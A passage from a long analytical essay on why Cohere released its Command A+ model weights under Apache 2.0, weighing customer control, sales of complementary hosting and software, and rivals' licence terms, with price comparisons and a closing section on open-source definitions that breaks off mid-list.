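Customers also need people who can install, secure, test and adapt the model. Even Bell Canada, a large telecoms company, has Cohere's engineers working alongside its own on custom models. Michel Richer, the president of Bell AI, does not want anyone in a foreign jurisdiction to decide what Bell can run. He also values Cohere's help, which he says most other suppliers don't offer. A small public agency would probably need more help than Bell. An agency that builds its agents in North will also depend on Cohere for that software, because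 the Apache licence covers the model but not North.

Running the weights therefore protects a customer from a sudden cut-off, but not from chip shortages, ageing models or a lack of skilled staff. The benefit is narrower than the phrase "AI independence for all" in Cohere's launch post suggests, but it is still valuable to organisations that cannot stop work while they look for another supplier.

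### What Apache 2.0 adds to a paid private deployment

Cohere was selling protection from a sudden cut-off before May 2026. At the government conference, Frosst said that customers could run Cohere's models disconnected from the internet, even in the Arctic. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere could not access such systems remotely or revoke service. These customers had the model on their own machines, but their right to use it commercially came from a contract with Cohere.

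A bank could be running Command A under a three-year agreement when Cohere doubles the price at renewal. Cohere cannot switch the model off remotely, but the bank may have no right to keep using it after the agreement ends. Cohere's contracts are private, and some may be more generous. Without that right, the bank must pay the higher price or move to another model and repeat months of testing. With Command A+, it can let the agreement end, keep the model and buy only the support it wants. If it prefers to renew, it can bargain harder because Cohere knows it could leave. It can also keep the model if Cohere goes bankrupt or changes its policy after the planned merger with Aleph Alpha.

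The licence also lets the bank hire any contractor to adapt Command A+ and any cloud company to host it, so the bank can move the model without asking Cohere. This matters even more to firms that cannot afford GPUs. They will always depend on a host, but they are safer if several hosts compete to run the same model.

Apache 2.0 also gives this control to organisations that have no contract with Cohere. Bailey Kacsmar, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who was on the conference panel with Frosst, warned that when companies sell privacy, it goes to those who can pay. A university hospital with two H100s can now run Command A+ on patient records without buying anything from Cohere, but it gets no support, and nobody has to fix the model if it fails. A paying customer can negotiate for both, so a large bank may well want a contract as well as the public licence.

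The third premise is sound, but it does not fully explain why Cohere chose Apache 2.0, which also lets competitors make money from Command A+. Cohere could have let every organisation use the weights permanently for its own business while forbidding rivals to host or resell the model. That would have solved the bank's renewal problem, although it would have left smaller firms with fewer hosts to choose from.

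The argument from control also cannot explain the timing, because Frosst and Gomez were already making it when businesses still needed an agreement to use the Command weights. In July Frosst promised that Cohere would keep releasing "open-weight and open-source models", and in September the company published North Small Translate for non-commercial use only. That was consistent with his promise, which covered both kinds of release. But a business that relies on a translation model has the same reason to fear a refusal or a price rise as one that relies on Command A+, so Cohere must have had a further reason for licensing the two models differently.

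## The business reason: free weights and paid software

A company can profit from giving a product away if the people who take it then buy something else it sells. Economists call two products complements when people use them together, so that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Cheap printers, for example, help sell ink. On this explanation, Cohere gave away the weights of Command A+ to increase demand for its software, hosting and engineering help.

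Some invented figures show when this works. Suppose a bank will pay at most $1 million a year for an assistant that searches its documents. A licence for the model costs $300,000, and the GPUs, software and staff cost another $800,000, so the bank drops the project. If the model is free, the bank goes ahead, and Cohere can sell it some of the rest. But a second bank, which would have paid $1.2 million, now keeps the $300,000 that it would have given Cohere. The release raises Cohere's profit only if

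*n* × *s* > *k* × *f*

Here *n* is the number of new customers, *s* is the profit Cohere makes by selling each of them other products, *k* is the number of customers who stop paying for a licence, and *f* is the fee each of them used to pay.

### What Cohere has said and what others infer

Frosst gave part of this explanation a week after the release, when he predicted that free use would bring Cohere more business. The claim that Cohere gave away the weights in order to sell North and hosting is an inference from its products and finances.

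That inference draws partly on analysts' reports. In February 2026, three months before the release, Futurum's *Cohere’s Multilingual & Sovereign AI Moat Ahead of a 2026 IPO* described a strategy of bringing the model to the customer's data, aimed at regulated firms that hesitate to use a shared API. Sacra's *Cohere* attributes the company's growth in 2026 to new customers and larger contracts after the launch of North. Both describe how Cohere makes money, but neither explains why it changed the licence.

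Spheron, which rents out GPUs, thinks Command A+ is aimed at the same buyers as Cohere's private deployments and Model Vault. It advises companies that mainly want control of their data to try the free model before they sign a contract with Cohere. This advice is not neutral, since Spheron would like those companies to rent its GPUs instead. But it still fairly describes the risk Cohere took, because the free model could replace the paid products as easily as it could help sell them.

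### What Cohere sells around the model

Cohere announced a new version of North, its software for AI agents, on 5 October. According to Cohere's *North 2*, administrators can cap spending for each user or the whole organisation, and the software can run in a cloud, in the customer's own data centre or on air-gapped machines. Customers can use Cohere's models in North or bring their own.

Private deployments bring in most of Cohere's revenue, mainly as software licence fees, according to Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR*.

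Model Vault is for customers who would rather not manage machines. According to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, they choose whether Cohere runs the model in the United States, the European Union or Canada, and pay by the hour for each GPU. In September Cohere added an encrypted version, which uses special hardware to protect data even while the model processes it, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read it. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit, but a model normally has to process it unencrypted.

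Cohere describes API access to Command A+ as free up to a limit on the model's own page, but its general pricing guide lists the model among those priced by the token. The model page is more specific, so it is probably more reliable. According to both pages, a business that depends on Cohere to run the model has to pay.

Cohere also sells search models, Embed and Rerank, which complement Command A+. A document assistant usually needs an embedding model, such as Embed, to turn each passage into a list of numbers so that software can find passages close in meaning to a question. A reranker, such as Rerank, then puts the most useful passages first, and a model such as Command A+ writes an answer from them. A bank that adopts the free model for document search will therefore probably need something like Embed and Rerank.

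Cohere's *Supported Models* lists many models from other developers that customers can run on Model Vault, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Cohere therefore earns hosting fees even from customers who prefer a competitor's model, and it can sell them North too. This confirms that Cohere treats hosting and software as businesses in their own right. But it also complicates the explanation, because if any open model can increase demand for hosting and software, Cohere did not need to give away its own.

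Cohere may still gain more from Command A+ than from Qwen, because its engineers know Command A+ best. That makes Cohere the obvious choice for customers who want help adapting the model.

### A year on rented GPUs and on Model Vault

A customer that wants to run Command A+ without buying hardware can rent two H100s, the minimum for the 4-bit version. Cantech's *Why GPU Cloud Pricing Is So Confusing in 2026* gives a June price of $1.38 to $1.87 per GPU-hour on Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their machines. VESSL AI (2026), a cloud company, listed $2.39 in March, and Spheron charged from $3.38 in August. Renting two H100s for a year (8,760 hours) at Spheron's rate costs about $59,200.

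Cohere's *Standard Vault Pricing* listed Model Vault at $57.50 an hour in August for one instance, which is one running copy of the model with the hardware it needs. By December Cohere had switched to charging per GPU, so this rate is only a guide to what a customer would pay now.

| Option | Hourly price | Cost of a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Two H100s on Vast.ai (June) | $1.38–$1.87 per GPU | $24,200–$32,800 |
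| Two H100s from VESSL AI (March) | $2.39 per GPU | $41,900 |
| Two H100s from Spheron (August) | $3.38 per GPU | $59,200 |
| One Model Vault instance (August) | $57.50 per instance | $503,700 |

The last figure is probably higher than a regular customer would have paid. Cohere gave discounts of 26% to 29% on its search models to customers who committed for a year. It did not publish the equivalent price for Command A+, but a similar discount would have cut the bill to between $360,000 and $375,000.

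The two services also differ. A customer that rents bare GPUs has to install the model, secure it, keep it running and handle surges in use. A pair of H100s may be too slow for a large bank, and a Model Vault instance may well contain more hardware. Even so, the gap at list prices is about $444,500 a year, enough to pay two engineers $200,000 each and rent a spare pair of GPUs from VESSL AI. A company that already employs such engineers has little financial reason to choose Model Vault, but one that would have to hire them might have one.

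Anyone may use Command A+ commercially for free, but Cohere charged $57.50 an hour to host it, at least as much as for any older Command model. Command A cost $40 an hour, or $48 on a larger instance. North Mini Code also cost $57.50, although it has only 30 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as Command A+. Customers were evidently paying mostly for machines and service. The business explanation depends on this, because it meant Cohere could give away the weights without having to cut its hosting price.

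### The licence income at stake

Cloud price lists give a rough idea of what Cohere used to charge for commercial permission. Microsoft offered the earlier Command A on Azure at $17.125 per GPU-hour, a charge it says compensates the model's provider. On two GPUs, that is $34.25 an hour, or about $300,000 for a year of continuous use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists Command A at the same $34.25 per hour for each host machine, and warns that infrastructure may cost extra.

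This suggests a value of about $300,000 for *f*, the yearly fee that Cohere loses when a customer of this size switches to free weights. The true average could be much lower, because large customers negotiate discounts, cloud providers may keep a share, and many installations do not run all year.

The total revenue at stake is harder to estimate. Cohere reached $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, according to an investor memo that CNBC obtained and BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* summarises. If 85% of that came from private deployments, as Sacra estimates, those contracts were worth about $204 million a year. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the contracts in force at a given moment, so it exceeds what a fast-growing company takes in during the year.

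That is an upper limit, and the real loss must be far smaller. Private contracts also cover North, support and custom models, which the Apache licence does not give away. Customers still need commercial permission to use the older Command models. Some may also keep paying for Command A+ so that somebody is responsible when it fails.

The same memo put Cohere's gross margin at 70%, meaning that supplying its products cost 30 cents for each dollar of sales. If that margin applied to every product, the August price list would show how many new customers Cohere needs for each licence fee it loses:

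- A customer that takes a mid-sized Embed 4 instance and a large Rerank 4 Pro instance for a year pays $97,500, which gives Cohere a profit of about $68,000. Cohere would need four or five such customers to replace one $300,000 fee.
- A customer that runs Command A+ on Model Vault all year at the full hourly rate pays $503,700, for a profit of about $353,000. One such customer would be enough.

The second case is optimistic because hosting probably earns less than 70%, given the cost of GPUs. But the comparison shows that the search models alone are unlikely to pay for the release. Cohere needs a good share of the new users to buy hosting, North or a full private deployment.

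### Companies that host the model without paying Cohere

The main objection is that other companies can sell the same complements, including hosting, without paying Cohere. They can afford to charge less because, unlike Cohere, they did not pay to train the model.

Microsoft already sells the model directly. In *Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026*, it offers pay-as-you-go prices or reserved capacity, with a single bill and its own support, and advertises that customers depend on no third party. Microsoft may have agreed to share revenue with Cohere in return for technical help, but the licence does not require it to.

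Cohere loses little by letting small hosts sell access to Command A+. GPU rental is crowded, and prices for the same chip differ by more than a factor of two, so a company that only adds a free model to rented machines will struggle to make much profit. Every customer these hosts attract also learns to use a Cohere model, and may later pay for North or for help from Cohere's engineers. Cohere itself benefits from being free to host other companies' models, as it does with DeepSeek and Qwen on Model Vault.

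The reply is weaker in Microsoft's case. Regulated firms often have a contract with Microsoft already, and its security team is far larger than Cohere's. Microsoft can also sell these firms software for agents, and Cohere would then lose both the licence fee and the sale that was supposed to replace it. Cohere's best protection is its promise of independence from large American suppliers, which helps only with buyers who value that independence.

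Cohere also lost a way to collect potential customers' contact details when it dropped the download form it had used for the older models. A company that released weights mainly to find buyers for its software might have kept the form, since Apache 2.0 allows a developer to ask for an email address before a download. Cohere may have judged that the form put off more people than its salespeople could win as customers.

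### Revenue and funding since the release

Cohere says its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. Sacra put that revenue at about $150 million in October 2025, so it was probably around $400 million a year later. Cohere also reported a twentyfold rise in customers, to 300. That would mean it had only 15 customers a year earlier, paying an average of $10 million each. It seems more likely that Cohere changed what it counts as a customer, or that the customer figure covers only some of its products.

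These numbers show no jump in revenue after May. By the same estimates, recurring revenue rose by 60% in the last months of 2025, from $150 million to $240 million, and then by roughly two thirds in the first nine months of 2026. Growth appears to have slowed, though the estimates are too rough to show by how much. Only four months of the period came after the release, and a large bank can easily take longer than that to choose a supplier. The figures neither confirm nor refute the business explanation.

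Cohere can afford to wait for a return. In October 2026 investors valued the company at $20.5 billion before adding new money, almost three times the figure that Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reported thirteen months earlier. Dina reports that Schwarz Group is leading the new round with $600 million and that the Canadian government will invest up to $1.14 billion. Cohere's chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of" the target. The company plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030. It hopes to be profitable by 2029.

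Investors who pay for growth may accept some lost licence income if the free release makes the model better known. The inequality above is therefore a weaker test of Cohere's motives, because Cohere's managers may not have expected the release to pay for itself within a year or two.

A stock-market listing would settle some of these questions, because Cohere would have to publish much more detailed accounts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Cohere Looking to IPO ‘Soon,’ CEO Gomez Says* (2025) reports that Gomez hoped to list the company soon. *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* (Rieger, 2026) reports that by November Gomez was calling the timing uncertain. Anthropic had just ended its first day on the stock market worth nearly $1.3 trillion, but technology shares fell the next day. Cohere also has plenty of private money.

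### Aleph Alpha and the other acquisitions

Cohere has been buying companies that give it more to sell alongside a model. It first announced the merger with Aleph Alpha in April, a month before it released Command A+. Schwarz Group promised its $600 million in structured financing at the same time, according to Chowdhry's *Cohere And Aleph Alpha*. The deal needed approval from Aleph Alpha's shareholders and the authorities.

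Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed an agreement in September to combine under the name Cohere. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will remain as a research centre, and the company's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become Cohere's chief operating officer when the deal closes. The agreement still needed final regulatory approval when it was signed, but on 13 November Cohere counted Aleph Alpha among four transactions it had "completed" this year. It may have been referring to the signed agreement.

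The other three are Reliant AI, which works in biopharma and healthcare; AISLE, whose software finds and fixes security flaws; and cubic, which makes a code review tool. AISLE's co-founder Ondrej Vlcek will run a new cybersecurity business inside Cohere. A company that adopts a free Cohere model for programming might well pay for software that checks the resulting code.

The merger with Aleph Alpha fits the business explanation particularly well. It should give Cohere staff in Germany and long-standing relationships with European public bodies, which would help it sell services that a company hosting the model from afar could not easily provide. But Cohere would probably have wanted those customers under any licence, so the acquisitions show only that it had products and services to sell alongside the model.

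### The licences Cohere chose afterwards

The two explanations predict different later releases. If Cohere mainly wants to sell complements, it should give away the models that attract customers and keep charging for the ones those customers then need. If it mainly wants customers to control the models they rely on, it should give away its profitable models too.

| Model | What it does | Public licence on the weights | Paid use |
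|---|---|---|---|
| North Mini Code | Writes and edits code | Apache 2.0 | Model Vault |
| North Small Translate | Translates text | Non-commercial use only | Commercial permission from Cohere |
| Transcribe 2 and Transcribe 2 Nano | Turn speech into text | Apache 2.0 | Model Vault |
| Embed 5 | Finds relevant passages | None named in the Model Vault documentation | Cohere's hosted services |
| Rerank 5 | Orders search results | None named in the Model Vault documentation | Cohere's hosted services |
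| Parse | Extracts content from documents | None named in the Model Vault documentation | Model Vault |

Cohere had not released a newer Command model by early December. Its August price list also included a model called North Large, at the same hourly rate as Command A+, but did not specify its licence.

The search models are the most useful test of the business explanation because they are the clearest complements of Command A+. Cohere sold earlier versions of Embed and Rerank without publishing their weights, and it now also sells the two models with Parse in a bundle called Compass. If the weights of the latest versions are private too, a bank can download the model that writes its answers but must pay Cohere or use another supplier for the models that find the right passages, as the business explanation predicts. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the Model Vault documentation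 names no public licence for the search models but names none for Command A+ or Transcribe either.

North Small Translate also supports the business explanation. It has the same number of parameters as Command A+ and similar hardware needs, so size cannot explain why Cohere treated it differently. A translation model is closer to a finished product. A publisher that uses one to translate manuals may not need agents or a search system, so Cohere would have little else to sell it. A model like Command A+ is much more useful when connected to a company's files and programs, which is what North does.

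Transcribe 2 fits this pattern less neatly. Cohere released it on 7 December under Apache 2.0, together with a smaller version of 450 million parameters, and points out that people can use it in ordinary dictation apps. Speech recognition is as much a finished product as translation, but Cohere gave it away. There could still be a business reason, since transcripts of meetings and calls give agents more material to work with, and North and Compass customers can use the model too. But translated documents also give agents more material. Because the business explanation could account for Cohere's decision to give a model away or not, the two decisions give it little support.

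The smaller models may have a simpler purpose, which is marketing. Cohere's *North Mini Code* presents the 30-billion-parameter model as a programming tool for developers with modest hardware. Cohere would earn little by licensing it to individual programmers, many of whom would use someone else's free model instead. If Cohere gives it away, some programmers who like it will recommend Cohere at work. Giving away the smaller model also costs Cohere much less than giving away its strongest language model did.

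Cohere has not made North itself open source, but it plans to publish the software that runs models on Model Vault. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the aim is to let independent auditors check that the service does not record or leak data. The plan somewhat supports the argument from control, because it would open part of a paid product. But customers would still pay Cohere for the machines and for running the service, and more of them might trust it with confidential data if outsiders could inspect the code.

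## The view that Cohere was catching up with rivals' licences

A less flattering explanation is that Cohere gave up little by allowing commercial use of Command A+. By May 2026, several rivals offered strong language models that businesses could use without paying for a licence. On this view, a non-commercial licence would have earned Cohere few fees and sent many potential users elsewhere.

This explanation is an inference from the dates and terms of other companies' releases. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open OLMo models, came close to making the argument a year earlier. In Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (2025), he saw a big opportunity for Western developers with permissive licences. He added in a footnote that he was thinking of Cohere, but that its models tended to have non-commercial licences.

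### Models already available on permissive terms

On 24 April 2026, less than four weeks before Command A+ came out, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes. DeepSeek (2026) put the weights and code under the MIT licence, a permissive licence shorter than Apache 2.0. Anyone may use, change and sell the work if copies keep the copyright notice and licence text, though it has no express patent grant. The smaller V4 model has 285 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 143 GB and just fit on the two H100s that Command A+ needs.

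Another Chinese company, Z.ai, released its 754-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 the same month, according to Tech and Business' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.1 Language Model Under MIT License*. When Command A+ appeared, VentureBeat placed it behind the latest DeepSeek and GLM models on broad measures of ability.

However, Cohere already faced strong Chinese models on permissive terms when it published Command A for non-commercial use only in March 2025. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence two months earlier. If such competition made a non-commercial licence pointless, it should have done so well before May 2026.

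Western releases fit the timing better. Lambert wrote in May 2025 that many Western companies would not use Chinese models on any terms. The leading alternatives were Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and he thought their restrictive licences would probably stop IT departments from approving them. The table lists some of the main Western open-weight models released from April 2025 until Command A+ came out.

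| Model | Developer | Release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta (US) | April 2025 | Meta's own, with a user threshold |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral (France) | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Devstral 2 | Mistral (France) | December 2025 | Modified MIT, with a revenue cap |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia (US) | December 2025 | Nvidia's own, commercial use allowed |
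| Trinity Large | Arcee (US) | January 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Google (US) | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

In early 2025, a bank that refused Chinese models had to choose mainly between a restrictive licence and a paid one. By the following spring, it could choose among general-purpose models that four American and French developers had released under Apache 2.0. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single H100. Google had replaced its own terms for Gemma, which included a list of prohibited uses, with Apache 2.0 a month before Cohere chose that licence.

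The exceptions in the table show what the other companies still wanted to control. Meta requires a separate licence from any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Products built on Llama 4 must display "Built with Llama", and the name of any derivative model must begin with "Llama". Meta also does not license its multimodal models, which include all of Llama 4, to companies based in the European Union, so a German bank could not build on Llama 4.

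Mistral's condition affects far more companies than Meta's threshold. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, quotes the clause in the Devstral 2 licence that withholds all rights from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. The clause also covers modified versions, including those that other companies provide. A start-up may therefore use Devstral 2 for free, but a large bank needs a separate agreement even for its own programmers to use it. Mistral released the smaller model in the same family, Devstral Small 2, under plain Apache 2.0.

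### How free models reduce what Cohere can charge

A developer can charge for permission to use its model only if customers prefer it to the free ones. Let *v* be what Cohere's model is worth to a customer each year and *w* what the best free alternative is worth to the same customer, both after the cost of running them. The highest licence fee that a new customer would accept is

*f* = *v* − *w*

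and if *w* is larger than *v*, the customer will pay nothing.

Suppose a bank values Cohere's model at $1.2 million a year and the best free model at $800,000. It would pay up to $400,000 a year for a licence, more than the roughly $300,000 implied by Microsoft's list price for Command A. If a better free model comes out that the bank values at $1.15 million, the most it will pay for Cohere's falls to $50,000, even though Cohere's model is no worse than before.

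Customers differ in both values, so the fee would not disappear for all of them at once. A bank that rules out Chinese models has a lower *w* than one that accepts them, and an organisation that needs good Arabic may value Cohere's model more highly. Existing customers would also have to test a replacement and rebuild their software around it, so they would pay somewhat more to stay. The claim that Cohere gave up little is therefore most plausible for new customers with ordinary needs.

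### Chinese developers' licences after May 2026

Several of the Chinese companies whose models had put pressure on Cohere added conditions to their licences. This suggests that permissive licences had not simply become standard, since other developers would then have kept adopting them.

| Developer | Licence going into May 2026 | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | MIT (V4) | MIT (V4-Pro, August) |
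| Z.ai | MIT (GLM-5.1) | MIT (GLM-5.2, June); MIT plus a security review for the largest hosts (GLM-5.3, August) |
| Moonshot AI | Modified MIT with a branding duty (Kimi K2 series) | Own licence that also restricts hosting (Kimi K3, July) |
| MiniMax | Non-commercial without written permission (M2.7) | Commercial use allowed, with permission needed above a revenue threshold (M3) |
| Alibaba | Apache 2.0 on smaller Qwen models, top models closed | Apache 2.0 on Qwen3.8-27B; own licences on Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (August) |

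DeepSeek is the only company in the table that kept the same terms throughout. NVIDIA's catalogue page *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, for the August model that replaced the V4-Pro preview, still lists the MIT licence.

Z.ai had made a selling point of its permissive terms. When it released GLM-5.2 in June, it promised "no regional limits", in a passage that SemiAnalysis quotes. Two months later, it added a security review to the licence for GLM-5.3. Companies that sell access to the model and have group revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass the review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what it involves. The clause would matter to Microsoft or Amazon, but *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT firm noze, concludes that the licence works like the MIT licence for any European company of normal size.

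Moonshot's condition affects many more hosts. Under the K2 licence, products only had to display the model's name if they had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps that requirement and adds a rule for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let outsiders send their own inputs to a model or train it further. Such a business needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million a year. The licence counts all the group's revenue, although the newsletter Roo describes the threshold as revenue from hosting K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it.

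The K3 licence exempts internal use, so a bank of any size may run the model for its own staff without asking permission or displaying anything. But the bank would need far more hardware than for Command A+. The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes, and just loading them would require the memory of twenty H100s.

Alibaba released some models under open licences and kept others closed. It had not published weights for any Max model since that line began in January 2025, and from late 2025 it kept all its top models closed. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* (2026) suggests that the company wanted revenue more than reach, and notes that the shift followed changes in the Qwen team's leadership. Alibaba also restricted its WAN video models. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 had Apache 2.0 licences and more than 30 million downloads between them, according to AI Central, but from version 2.5 customers could use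 WAN only through Alibaba's cloud.

In July 2026, days after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba promised to open its largest model. Lambert wrote that "something is changing", The Next Web's *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* reported. Alibaba published the weights in August, and Qwen, its model team, called this the first open release of a Max-class model. The downloadable version handles only text, but customers of Alibaba's service can also send the model images.

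Hosting companies and makers of "AI work assistants" need a separate licence for Qwen3.8-Max if their revenue exceeds $50 million a year. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* contrasts these terms with the plain Apache licence on the 27-billion-parameter model. Forkast argues that Alibaba wants to charge or control companies that build competing services on its technology.

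On 24 August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its hosting rule is stricter than the Max model's because it has no revenue threshold. Under the Qwen Community License 1.0, a company of any size needs a separate licence to sell access to the model, or if its product is mainly an assistant for coding or office work. The definition of such assistants excludes single-purpose tools, such as translators, and assistants that are only one feature of a larger product. Internal use is free.

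Cohere's North would probably count as an AI work assistant under that definition. Cohere also hosts other companies' models on Model Vault, so it would need Alibaba's permission to offer Flash-Next there. Alibaba, however, can host Command A+ and build office software on it without asking Cohere.

### Why MiniMax tightened its terms and then loosened them

MiniMax released M2.7 in April 2026 under a licence that required written permission for any commercial use. It first called this a modified MIT licence, which angered users. Ryan Lee, a MiniMax employee, replied on the company's Hugging Face page that some colleagues had opposed publishing the weights at all, and that these terms were the best he could get. He also said the licence restricted hosts because some companies were serving badly compressed or wrongly configured copies under MiniMax's name, and people who tried them concluded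 that the model was mediocre.

Several users answered that trademark law would solve this problem better. MiniMax could let anyone run the model but allow only hosts that met its standards to use its name. Cohere kept its trademark rights when it released Command A+, but people who try a poor copy on someone else's service might still blame Cohere for bad answers.

MiniMax relaxed the rules for its next model, M3, and Lee thanked users for their feedback, according to PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*. A company may now use the model in commercial products after sending a single notice, and needs permission only if those products earn more than $20 million a year. The company must still display "Built with MiniMax M3". MiniMax also forbids military use, which rules the model out for some government customers that Cohere wants.

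### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may soon add conditions of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already released as open source would be exempt, and that new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

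The proposal would not change the availability of the DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 weights. But a Chinese developer whose next model is covered by the list would need government approval before publishing it. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would stay freely exportable, so the effect may be small. The draft came five months after Cohere's decision, so it could not have influenced it, but it could make Command A+ more attractive to buyers who worry about future supply.

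### Evidence that licence terms change adoption

The catching-up view assumes that a restrictive licence drives users away. Lambert's evidence for this came from his industry contacts. He told readers they would have to trust his "hearsay", and admitted that his work on OLMo, which has a permissive licence, made him biased. In April 2025, Willison had similarly thought that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because good alternatives existed, and that it could be the deciding factor for some users.

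The dispute over M2.7 shows how this might happen. One user asked whether writing a commercial application with the model's help counted as commercial use. Lee said that whether businesses had to pay depended on how they used the model, and asked them to write in. A company lawyer can't approve a model on that basis. Another user, who liked the model and had the hardware to run it, said the uncertainty might force them to switch to something else. Someone later asked MiniMax to apply the M3 terms to M2.7 so that they could use it professionally.

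A commenter in that discussion also claimed that Gemma 3 had received far less attention than its quality deserved because of its licence, and that Google chose Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 for this reason. Google did make the change, but the commenter offered no evidence of its motive. These complaints come from people who care enough about licences to argue about them online, so they are weak evidence of how many users leave.

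Download figures are less one-sided but hard to interpret. On 2 September, noze counted 441,348 downloads of GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the plain MIT licence, and 94,403 of GLM-5.3, which has the extra clause. But Flash is also less than half the size, so many more people can run it. The gap was not stable either, since a later Hugging Face listing, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives 442,064 downloads for the larger model. The clause affects only the very largest hosts, so it probably deterred few people.

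Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is better evidence against the assumption. Its licence is one of the strictest in the table for hosts, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports that it had more than three million downloads about two months after its release. On the day Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own prices.

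These cases are consistent with users caring mainly about restrictions that affect them. M2.7 required permission for every commercial use and drew anger. Flash-Next and K3 restrict hosts and makers of competing products but let a company use the model internally for free, and people downloaded or hosted them despite the terms. Downloads don't show whether IT departments approve such models, because an employee can download one for a weekend experiment without asking anyone. A proper test would compare the same weights under two licences.

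The old Command licence, like the one on M2.7, limited even a company's internal use, and that kind of restriction is the most likely to drive users away. This gives reasonable support to the central point of the catching-up view, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

### Why Cohere waited, and why it chose plain Apache 2.0

Cohere released Command A Reasoning for non-commercial use in August 2025, the same month in which OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. It may have been too late for Cohere to reconsider the licence. By the time Cohere was preparing Command A+, Mistral and Arcee had followed OpenAI, and a customer that avoided Chinese models had several good free options. Cohere was also about to replace four models with one, so it was a convenient time to change the terms. This account is plausible, but it could explain a change at the end of 2025 almost as well as one in May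 2026.

Gomez's remark that the change was "not an obvious decision" fits poorly with this view. If the power to charge had become nearly worthless, few people at Cohere should have needed persuading to give it up. People at the company may have disagreed about how much it was still worth, since Cohere had paying customers whose contracts included the right to use its models.

The rivals that tightened their terms had different businesses to protect. Moonshot and Alibaba sell access to their own models by the token, so a cloud company that hosts the same weights competes with them. Both also offered their new models as paid services before publishing the weights, eleven days before in the case of Moonshot's K3. Cohere published the Command A+ weights on the day of release. It earns most of its revenue from private deployments, so a ban on hosting would have protected a smaller part of its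 income.

Bargaining power probably mattered too. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026) describes K3 as the best-performing open-weight model until then and ranks Qwen3.8-Max second among open models at its launch. Developers in that position can expect users to accept some licence conditions. Command A+ trailed the leading open models when it came out, so Cohere was less able to impose them. DeepSeek is a counterexample, because it kept the MIT licence on models that were among the strongest available.

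Even so, Cohere could have caught up with a more restrictive licence than plain Apache 2.0. Mistral's revenue cap and Kimi's branding requirement both existed before May 2026, and a licence that allowed internal use but restricted hosting would have matched what most rivals offered the bank.

Cohere may have judged that the hosting fees from a custom licence weren't worth the users it would lose. A company's lawyers have to read new terms and decide what "Model as a Service" means, whereas many companies have already approved Apache 2.0 for other software. Lambert's argument about IT departments therefore supports a standard licence as well as a generous one. But Cohere risked putting off those departments with its stricter terms for North Small Translate.

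## Whether Command A+ counts as open source, and why it matters in European law

Cohere Labs described Command A as an "open weights research release" in its model card. When Cohere changed the licence for Command A+, it also changed the model card's description to "open source model". Some people don't accept the new label because they ask for more than a permissive licence on the weights. European law has its own test, and a developer whose model passes it has less paperwork to do.

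### The licence test and the 2024 definition

Many people consider Command A+ open source because of its licence. VentureBeat did so, calling Apache 2.0 a "true, OSI-approved open-source license". The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software and decides which licences meet it.

The practical case for this test is that a company with a model's weights can train them further on its own documents and get a changed model without seeing the original data. Source code matters more for an ordinary program, because a programmer who has only the finished form can run it but can hardly change it. In a presentation on the debate, OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network for organisations that manage open-source software, lists this argument among the criticisms of stricter tests. Critics point to the thousands of derivatives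 of Meta's Llama, which people made without Meta's training code.

The OSI does not accept the licence test for AI. In 2024 it published the Open Source AI Definition, which applies the usual freedoms of open source to AI systems. To make those freedoms real, the Open Source Initiative requires developers to release three things:

- information about the training data, detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system"
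- "the complete source code used to train and run the system", including the code that filtered the data
- the parameters, on terms that the OSI has approved

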